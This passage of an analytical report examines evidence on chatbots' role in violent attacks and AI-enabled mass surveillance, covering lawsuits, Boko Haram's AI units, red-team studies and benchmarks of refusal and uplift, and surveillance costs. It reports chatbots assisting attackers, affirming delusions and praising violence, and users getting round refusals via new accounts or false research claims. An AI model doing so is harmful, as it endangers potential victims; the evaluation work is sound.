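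OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on stored communications as reasons for secrecy. The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for it, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the complaints were due on the public record by 8 December, and that the parties would then propose redactions to the full logs. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

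### The rules on telling the police

OpenAI published a summary of its policy in August 2025, two months after it banned Van Rootselaar. A small team reviewed conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to hurt others, and might refer a case to the police if the threat was imminent and serious. After the shooting, the company loosened this test so that a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canadian leaders that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

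It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. Police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them. She did not use those guns in the attack. A call from OpenAI would have added to several earlier warnings that had not been enough to prevent it, although police might have taken a warning specifically about gun violence more seriously.

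More referrals also have drawbacks. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms. The rules also work only if OpenAI sees the conversation. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans, and an industry source said these are often a "total blind spot", because AI companies promise business customers to look at their accounts only in exceptional circumstances.

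### Boko Haram's AI teams

The fullest evidence of organised use comes from Nigeria, where the jihadist movement Boko Haram has fought an insurgency for years. *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (July 2026), by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, which helped her win their trust.

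The interviewees said that both of the movement's main factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They described specialist units that managed the accounts and paid subscriptions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up the chain of command and received answers the same way. The units had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. They asked about captured equipment, faulty weapons, explosives and plans of attack, and they reviewed operations afterwards. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, but trained users said they could usually get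 round the refusals.

This weakens the argument that terrorist groups are slow to take up AI. Boko Haram built an organisation around these tools, with budgets, training and rules of access. Anyone could subscribe to the tools, so Glazzard and colleagues are right that such groups mostly adapt ordinary products.

How much the group gained is far less certain. Former members described more powerful bombs and better use of small units. One said that the group had sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Commanders might well have learned that from the losses without AI. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. It does suggest, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, that several improvements together allowed operations "that would be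 impossible with any single enhancement alone", but interviews are weak evidence for that stronger claim.

People recalling their past can misplace events, exaggerate their own importance or tell a researcher what she seems to want to hear. Those who left the movement and agreed to talk may also differ from those who stayed. Without the conversations themselves, an outsider cannot tell whether a chatbot gave good advice or whether the credit belongs to a trainer. Because many interviewees agree that the AI teams existed, that claim is more believable than any particular story about what the teams achieved. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*). Most of the evidence comes from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have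 improved a good deal since then.

### Counting cases

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the organisation's incident tracker held more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation says that in each case AI served as an "operational assistant" to terrorists, other violent extremists or people committing mass violence. A group that used AI only for propaganda would presumably not be included.

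The total is good evidence that the practice exists and extends well beyond ChatGPT, but it does not show that the assistance mattered. If an attacker asks a chatbot for help, gets a useless answer and then kills ten people, the tracker could link ten deaths to AI. The tracker also leaves out cases that never became public, including any in which nobody examined the attacker's devices, so the true number of attackers who used AI may be much higher.

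Documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025, according to an article by Broekaert and Webber summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). This increase doesn't prove that the danger is rising. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million users, by OpenAI's count, and as chatbots become a normal way to look things up, more attackers will leave chat histories behind even if chatbots don't change what those attackers do. To learn whether AI increases the number of attacks, researchers would need to know how many would have happened without it.

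### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

A chatbot could affect whether a person attacks at all, or how much harm the attack does. The second effect is easier to put in numbers. With p₀ and p₁ again as the chances of success without and with AI, and if the chatbot never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked, then among attackers who used one:

share of successful attacks due to the chatbot = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

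Suppose that 40 attempts in 100 would succeed without a chatbot's help and 50 with it. The chatbot's help then accounts for (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5, or 20 percent, of the successful attacks, but nobody can tell which ten of the 50 needed it. A plaintiff in an American civil case usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault. On these figures alone, the plaintiffs in all 50 cases would lose. The chatbot would have to more than double the success rate before statistics alone favoured any of them.

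Evidence about the individual attacker can show more about AI's part. A complete, dated set of the attacker's chatbot conversations, read alongside search history, notes and purchases, might show that a plan existed before the first message, that it changed after a particular answer, or that the attacker had looked for something elsewhere and failed to find it. AI's effect on motive is harder to study, because researchers cannot ethically run an experiment that encourages people to commit murder. They could follow people whom specialists had judged similarly dangerous and compare those who confided in chatbots with those who did not, although the two groups might also differ in other ways.

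Court records seldom show whether AI changed what an attacker did. The Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead, so there will be no criminal trial. Where there is one, as in Florida, prosecutors have to prove what the defendant did and intended, but not that he would have acted differently without ChatGPT. Civil courts do consider causation, but they may dismiss a case on other grounds first. Even the FSU logs, which are precise to the minute, don't settle whether ChatGPT made a difference. Its last answer is very unlikely to have given the gunman his motive, since he was about to start shooting. It may have removed a practical obstacle, but a web search might have done the same.

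The people with the most direct experience are threat assessment specialists, who judge whether a troubled person is moving towards violence and try to intervene. Mother Jones interviewed five of them. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, described "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people find validation for their feelings and, within minutes, get a plan they could not have made alone. Another specialist, with psychiatric expertise, had seen half a dozen recent cases in which a chatbot's technical answers made insecure people feel powerful. The specialists think a chatbot shortens the path from a violent thought to an act because it combines information with affirmation.

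The specialists' evidence has gaps. Most spoke anonymously about confidential cases, and intervention ended those cases before any violence, so nobody knows which of the people involved would have attacked. The specialists also mainly see people who already seem dangerous. One cautioned that individual examples do not prove that AI alone can cause violence. Still, specialists who handled such cases before chatbots can compare them with recent ones, which few lawyers or police officers can do.

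OpenAI's reply that the answers were public facts addresses the knowledge a chatbot provides, but not its effect on a person's desire to kill. On knowledge, the reply is strong, especially for shootings and stabbings. The CSIS brief by Byman and Subrahmanian notes that attackers often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that not knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only thing holding attackers back. A lack of desire is also a barrier. If so, a chatbot may do little harm by repeating public facts, but could do a great deal by strengthening a person's desire to kill.

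Two other lawsuits concern that kind of influence. In August 2025 a disturbed man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had affirmed his belief that she had tried to poison him. In Florida, a wrongful-death suit alleges that Google's Gemini sent a man on delusional missions and later encouraged his suicide. On one of those missions, according to the suit, he was armed and came close to a mass killing near Miami airport. Google said that its safeguards generally work well but that AI models are not perfect. Neither set of claims is proven, but if they are accurate, the public availability of information would be no defence. The same applies to the reported praise in the Tumbler Ridge case, because praise is not information that Van Rootselaar could have found in a public source.

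## What tests of AI systems show about help with violence

Researchers can pose as would-be attackers and vary their questions to study what a chatbot would tell future attackers, which court records of past cases don't show. Tests of AI systems measure three things: whether a system answers, whether its answer gives more than a web search would, and whether people who have the system do better at the real task. These are separate measures because a chatbot may answer every question without making attackers more capable.

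### Whether chatbots answer

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They wrote 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations, bombings and the murder of a health-care executive, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*.

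Each scenario had four prompts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. Two suggested that the user was thinking about violence, for example by complaining about bullies and then asking about famous school shooters. The other two asked for something an attacker could use, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a gun. The researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot.

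The researchers sorted the responses into three groups: assisted, refused and not actionable. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, a response counted as assistance if the researchers judged that its information could support violence. References to weapons and guidance about locations both qualified, even without full instructions. The "assisted" group therefore includes both advice on choosing a weapon and maps that anyone could quickly find.

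On average, the chatbots gave actionable assistance about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent. Only Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, with refusal rates of 54 and 68 percent, according to HuffPost Greece's *8 στα 10 Chatbots Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης έχουν την τάση να βοηθούν*. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

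With 72 responses per chatbot, a refusal rate of 68 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The actual margin is wider because the researchers reused the same scenarios, so the responses were not independent. The study therefore does not firmly establish that Claude refuses more often than My AI, but it leaves little doubt that both refuse more often than Perplexity, which never refused.

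In one refusal, Claude declined to say where to buy knives in Dublin and pointed out that the user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. The question about shops would have been harmless on its own, so the study largely measures whether a chatbot connects a message with the ones before it. This is difficult because most talk about violence is innocent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that people bring up violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts, and that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise when a conversation is moving towards a threat.

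OpenAI and Google objected that newer models had replaced the ones in the study. The percentages may therefore be out of date, but the objection does not show that the newer models do better. Google also said that in its own review the current Gemini responded appropriately to the "vast majority" of prompts and gave nothing actionable beyond what a library or the open web contains (Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026)). The CCDH categories cannot test that last claim, which is about uplift, because they do not separate public facts from information that is harder to find.

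CCDH also campaigns, and its *AI companies must stop putting people at risk* uses the findings to collect signatures for a petition. That is a good reason to look closely at the scoring, but generous scoring alone cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Perplexity. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, claims that the risk is "entirely preventable". This goes beyond the evidence, since even Claude assisted in 31 percent of its responses.

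On 14 April 2026, a Mother Jones reporter who had investigated mass shootings for 14 years posed to ChatGPT as someone preparing for one. On one account, ChatGPT refused to help once the reporter hinted that the shooting would not be at a range. The reporter then opened another account, which took about a minute, and over roughly 20 minutes received detailed advice on weapons and tactics, along with plenty of praise. The reporter never openly stated a plan to kill anyone, but came very close. The safeguards eventually took effect, failed again when the reporter claimed to be doing research, and then held.

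OpenAI declined to answer questions about this test and said it had already strengthened its safeguards. A test by one person on one day cannot establish how often ChatGPT fails. But the result is a reason to distrust tests that use each question only once or twice, since they can easily miss rare answers.

### Encouragement in longer conversations

A threat assessment specialist who reviewed the Mother Jones transcript was more disturbed by ChatGPT's lack of pushback than by particular facts. He said that young mass shooters are often highly ambivalent and that almost nothing in ChatGPT's responses addressed such doubts. A test made up of factual questions would largely miss this problem.

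*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested how ten AI systems respond to users interested in extremist ideas. All three researchers work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, and Britain's AI Security Institute funded the project. Two analysts held separate conversations with the systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They played users who were curious about extremist ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. Each conversation began with two fixed prompts, then followed a loose script that let the analysts improvise. They scored 1,800 responses for risk, from one (clearly discouraging harm) to five (endorsing or facilitating it).

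About half of the responses challenged the user's views or tried to steer the user away from them. Most of the high-risk responses came from Arya, a chatbot belonging to Gab, a fringe social network used by far-right extremists. Of Arya's 180 responses, 162 were high risk, compared with about one in 30 from the nine mainstream systems. The high-risk responses mostly endorsed conspiracy theories and seldom called for violence outright.

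The mainstream systems' average score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. Alternatively, the later prompts may have been tougher, because analysts were instructed to press harder wherever a system's resistance weakened. A user with a grievance might do the same. Scores also barely differed between users who were merely curious and users who wanted to act, which is worrying because discouragement matters most for the second group.

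Companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, were more likely to agree with the user. Nomi affirmed the user's framing without challenging it in 48.9 percent of responses and Replika in 42.5 percent, compared with 3.3 to 7.2 percent for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

Some systems performed quite differently in the two studies. Meta AI assisted nearly every time in the CCDH study, but the ISD analysts recorded no response in which it actively encouraged or escalated harmful views. It seems to have supplied facts readily without urging users on. CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe", but in the ISD study its most common response was to challenge the user. The CCDH researchers had talked to a character from *Jujutsu Kaisen*, a Japanese series, while the ISD analysts had set up a character who was a loyal and honest friend. A safety score for this kind of system depends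 partly on the character tested.

*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, introduces a new benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), partly because few researchers have studied long conversations about violent extremism. A simulated user talks to the chatbot, and human experts check the scores. According to Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026), the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque killings in New Zealand, has since used the benchmark to test 11 chatbots. Simulated users make long conversations much cheaper to test, but researchers can't observe whether a simulated user would have become violent. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data connecting conversations about extremism with what people later do.

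### Whether the answer beats a web search

Google's defence of Gemini depends on a comparison with what people can already find. Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps the incident tracker, tried to make that comparison in a benchmark published on 1 July 2026. It put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. For each prompt, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time. The organisation then graded how much the model's answer added to what the searches had found. For answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the grade also depended on accuracy.

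About a third of the responses gave usable help that a search would not easily turn up. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time, so roughly three-quarters of the other responses must have contained such help. In 15 percent of all responses, the model began by refusing but then provided the content, so counting refusal phrases would have made the models look safer than they were.

The organisation also wrote prompts that had the same technical content but gave different reasons for the request. Models complied 17 percent of the time when the user openly declared a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research. A would-be attacker can lie about the reason, and the models have no way to check it.

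These averages include models that most people never use. Most people use a handful of closed chatbots, but 23 of the 27 models tested were open-weight. Two of those had been altered to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Assuming that the published averages include those two, that every model received the same number of prompts, and that the altered models complied whatever the stated reason, the other 25 complied with about 11 percent of openly harmful requests and 38 percent of those presented as research. A false reason would then make an even bigger difference for ordinary models than it does in the published averages.

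Refusals also depended heavily on the weapon. Models refused about 80 percent of prompts about explosives, but only about a third of those about blades, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Answering prompts about blades probably adds little to what people know, because almost anyone can use a knife. Help with chemical weapons is more serious, because a lack of expertise often stops people from making them.

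Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. The self-funded pilot used only English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist use the organization has identified. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, while a real user could ask again or build on an earlier answer. These limits are good reasons to think a persistent attacker would get more from a given model. But "a third" is not necessarily a minimum for popular chatbots, because a different choice of models could have produced a much lower average.

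The search comparison could also overstate how much the models add, if the software searched badly, or understate how much a chatbot helps a frightened or impatient beginner, if the software searched better than that person would. Even a perfect comparison between two texts would not show whether anyone could use the better one.

The benchmark's rankings are easier to trust than its percentages, at least at the top. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Claude was also the most cautious system in the CCDH study and the only one that consistently calmed conversations down in the ISD study. The three groups tested different model versions with different methods, so their agreement on Claude is better evidence than any single score. The benchmark found no general difference in safety between open-weight and closed models as released.

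### Whether people do better at the real task

Researchers can test whether access to AI makes people more capable by giving it to some people and not others and comparing how they perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

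The developers' safety classifiers, filters that detect dangerous content, were off. The trial therefore shows little about safeguards, but it shows more clearly what the models could do for a beginner.

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Those numbers are too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than they expected. They calculate that a trial with so few successes would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

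They then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowers the chance, to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 percent. The trial is therefore decent evidence against an enormous effect on an average beginner in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that there was no effect.

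Other results point to a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. If the trial had lasted longer, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks.

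Participants with AI also became less impressed with the models as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show careful handling. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have found these errors hard to notice. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers could check this.

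By late 2026 the models in this trial were more than a year old, and some of the problems it found may no longer occur. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make far fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Users are also getting more practice, and the participants had only four hours of training. Better text will probably help less with manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. But the trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials, so even success would have been a long way from making a weapon.

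### Why the results can point in different directions

A test in which chatbots nearly always help and a trial in which AI barely matters can both be right. In the terms used earlier for the chain from intent to harm, with p₁ and p₀ as the chances of success with and without the system's help:

added chance of success = chance that the system helps × (p₁ − p₀)

The CCDH study provides evidence on whether the system helps. Hong and colleagues removed one obstacle to getting help and measured something close to the difference in brackets. Tech Against Terrorism tried to judge from the text alone whether that difference could be greater than zero.

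Ranking chatbots by how often they refuse requests can make the more dangerous one look safer. Suppose one chatbot answers every request, but its answers are common knowledge and raise the chance of success only from 10 to 11 percent. Another answers one request in five, but its answers raise the chance from 10 to 30 percent. For someone who asks once, the first adds one percentage point on average and the second adds four.

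The tests also covered different kinds of violence. CCDH asked mainly about guns, knives, bombs and places, while the laboratory trial was about biology. The trial therefore doesn't show that chatbots give no real help to someone planning a shooting, and the CCDH study doesn't show that they could guide a beginner through making a virus. No trial could ethically measure success at a shooting. Researchers could instead have people plan a harmless event that needs similar preparation, but the result would not reflect the effect of fear or the need for secrecy.

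None of these comparisons measures encouragement very well, although a chatbot that keeps agreeing with its users could increase the number of people who intend violence. The ISD study comes closest, but its users were analysts playing a role, and none of them intended violence to begin with.

The small benefit found in the laboratory trial is more likely to understate than overstate how much current systems can help a beginner, because newer models are more capable. Refusal rates, however, could have risen or fallen since these tests, because a developer can change a model's training or filters with any release.

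## The argument that AI removes the limits on mass surveillance and censorship

Governments that want to control whole populations have usually lacked the staff to review everything citizens say, reliable knowledge of what citizens think, and the means to act against all their critics at once. People who fear AI-enabled social control argue that software can now do much of this work, so a government could watch everyone without employing a large part of the population. The argument is strong when applied to reading and sorting what people say, but much weaker when applied to finding out what they think.

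### What held earlier regimes back

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is a useful benchmark because it watched people unusually closely and much of its archive survives. By the late 1980s it employed 91,015 people full time, according to the Stasi Records Archive. Research reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) raised the estimated number of informers when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 from 174,000 to about 189,000. In a country of 16 million, that was one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85.

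This was still far too few to follow what everyone said. Suppose each East German spoke and wrote 7,500 words a day. Reading that at 250 words a minute takes half an hour, so one reader working eight hours a day could cover 16 people. If the Stasi's entire full-time staff had done only this, every day of the year, they would have covered about 1.5 million people, or 9 percent of the population. Someone would also have had to record and transcribe the speech. The Stasi therefore had to choose whom to watch closely.

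The information the Stasi did gather was hard to bring together. The Stasi Records Archive's *about the archives* page lists 111 kilometres of documents, along with file cards from about 5,700 separate indexes.

A government doesn't necessarily learn what people think by collecting more reports, either. People are careful around a colleague they suspect of being an informer, and officials whose careers depend on keeping their area calm have a reason to report that it is.

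Acting on information also takes money and public goodwill. A government has to pay people to question, prosecute and guard suspects, and each punishment can turn the suspects' friends and families against it. The Stasi intimidated dissidents and disrupted opposition groups for decades, but that did not save it once protest spread. Activists occupied its office in Erfurt on 4 December 1989, and a crowd stormed its Berlin headquarters six weeks later.

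### What AI changes at each step

Identifying people in public used to require an officer who knew them or had time to search through recordings. Facial recognition can now track individuals across a city in real time, as Barez, Friend and colleagues describe in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025). In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI will not produce an all-seeing police state, but they agree that it can identify known individuals in controlled settings and confirm who someone is when the police already have a suspect.

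AI's ability to interpret what people write is probably the more important change. Software that searches for forbidden words misses euphemisms and catches innocent uses of the same words. A language model can use context, summarise months of messages, and answer an official's questions about them in ordinary language. Security researcher Bruce Schneier and legal scholar Jon Penney stress this change in a July 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*. They write that computers have long collected people's locations, contacts and purchases, but human analysts were needed to make sense of what people said and did.

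AI can also link records, for example by matching a face at a checkpoint with a phone, a bank account and a series of messages. Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang already combine data from cameras, wifi and checkpoints this way, and their platform flags people it rates as risky. Barez and colleagues see this as a change in the purpose of surveillance, because the police try to anticipate offences as well as record them. Ranking suspects is the least reliable step, because it requires guessing what someone will do from records of what they have done.

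AI makes censorship faster. Barez and colleagues describe systems that analyse text, sound and images together, and report that Russian monitoring has led to the suppression of opposition posts within minutes. A post removed that quickly reaches few readers. A government could also leave the post up and use AI-run accounts to argue with the writer or change the subject. Earlier regimes had to pay people to write such replies.

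AI can also make it easier to act on information, but mainly for mild punishments. Schneier and Penney imagine systems that work like speed cameras for every rule, detecting offenses such as littering or jaywalking and fining the offender at once. A computer can also block a train ticket or suspend an account. Arresting people still takes police officers, and whether machines could replace them is a separate question.

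### What it would cost to read everything

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Assume that a country has 80 million people and that each produces 10,000 tokens a day in messages, posts and speech:

80,000,000 × 10,000 × 365 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ tokens a year

Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI prices on his blog, reported in November that small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cost $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, a year's reading would cost about $29 million, or 37 cents per citizen. More capable models cost more, but Anthropic's *Pricing* lists half-price rates for large jobs that can wait.

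| Model, at list prices in November 2026 | Price per million input tokens | Cost of a year's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, half-price rate | $0.05 | $15 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna or Muse Ember | $0.10 | $29 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $584 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $2.3 billion |

A government could screen all the text with a $0.10 model and use an $8 model only on the most suspicious 1 percent, for a total cost of about $53 million. At the reading speed assumed for the Stasi, five million people would have to work every day of the year to read the same amount.

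Prices have fallen quickly. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80 percent to $0.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By late September, OpenAI was charging $0.10 for the successor. The cost of the year's reading fell from about $290 million to $29 million in roughly two months. Prices can also rise, and Google scheduled the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December.

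List prices are only a rough guide to a government's costs, because it would probably run an open-weight model itself and pay for chips and electricity instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also costs $2 per million tokens, and Moonshot promised in October to publish the model's weights.

The sum leaves out several costs, including that of the text the model writes about what it reads. A 100-token note on each person each day would add only about $1.5 million at the small models' output price of $0.50 per million tokens. But Willison warns that prices per token can mislead, because some models generate far more text than others while reasoning. A model that reasoned at length about every message could cost many times more.

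Transcribing speech is also expensive. The assumed 10,000 tokens are about 50 minutes of talk. The cheapest transcription service in OpenAI's *Pricing* costs $0.003 a minute, so if all the tokens came from speech, transcribing them would cost about $4.4 billion a year. That is 150 times as much as having a small model read the transcripts, though a government could probably transcribe more cheaply with its own software.

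The government first has to collect the words. It would need microphones in kitchens to record conversations there. To read messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read, it would need access to people's phones or help from the company that runs the service. Storing text is easy by comparison, since the whole year's text would fit on several dozen large hard drives, but storing video from millions of cameras is much harder.

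The calculation also leaves out the work of dealing with people the system wrongly flags and acting on the correct results. It shows that a shortage of readers no longer protects a population, but $29 million is not the full cost of total surveillance.

### Persuading people instead of silencing them

A government that can change people's minds has less need to punish them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again.

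AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

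Forty-three debaters then trained for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They did not become significantly more persuasive. The humans matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in an AI conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

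This is worrying in a country where the government controls the AI, because AI can easily produce many claims, and they don't have to be true. AI also changed how much people gave in the fourth experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

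Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A government might try to compensate with repeated conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether their effects add up.

Such conversations would be cheap. Based on the average length of the AI's replies, it would write about 2,400 tokens in a six-turn conversation. At $10 per million tokens of output, writing that much to each of 80 million people would cost about $1.9 million. Getting that many people to take part would be harder. The research participants were paid volunteers, and their policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A government could get round this by controlling what popular chatbots will argue for, since hundreds of millions of people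 worldwide already talk to chatbots every week.

It is less clear whether a government's files on its citizens would make AI more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better than untailored ones. A larger set of experiments found that personalisation had only small effects and factual detail had much larger ones. If the second result is right, a government would not need to collect data on each citizen to use AI for mass persuasion.

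None of the participants had reason to fear their partner. People who believe that a chatbot reports to the police may pretend to agree with it without changing their minds. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can persuade willing strangers, but weaker evidence that it could persuade a frightened population.

### Whether frightened people give useful data

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance makes its own data less reliable. People who know that the government reads their messages invent slang, move to private channels or leave their phones at home. A model trained on their past behaviour then becomes less accurate. Many people also pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Officials distort the data further by hiding unrest when leaders want stability and exaggerating threats when leaders want vigilance.

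How damaging this is depends on what the government wants. If it wants to stop people from organising, their caution may be enough, because people who speak in code find it harder to reach strangers. Officials can also learn a code that millions understand, but it can still work for a few days, which may be long enough for a protest. In November 2022, Chinese demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which were easy to understand and contained no forbidden words.

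AI might reduce how much officials distort the information that reaches leaders in the capital, since those leaders could have a model read citizens' messages instead of relying on local reports. But local officials can still misuse a system they help to run. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

However, the objection is strong if a government wants to know how close people are to revolt. If people are pretending in their messages, reading more of them mostly turns up more pretence. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that rulers may mistake precise measurements for knowledge and become overconfident. A government could therefore be very good at finding individual critics and still be surprised by a mass uprising.

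### Flagging too many people or too few

Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which officials act. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may become opponents as a result. If officials raise the threshold to avoid this, they miss real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI cannot remove it. Having humans check every alert reduces mistakes, but alerts soon back up and the government loses the speed it wanted from AI.

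They expect governments to swing between strict and loose settings, as China did with its zero-Covid policy, their main example. Health codes determined who could travel or leave home, and wrongly confined some people who had no workable way to appeal. After nearly three years of restrictions, protests broke out in several cities, and the government abruptly relaxed the rules while detaining some of the protesters. The case is an imperfect test of the theory because lockdowns burdened nearly everyone, including people whose codes were correct, so the protests don't show how a population would react to errors that affect only a few people.

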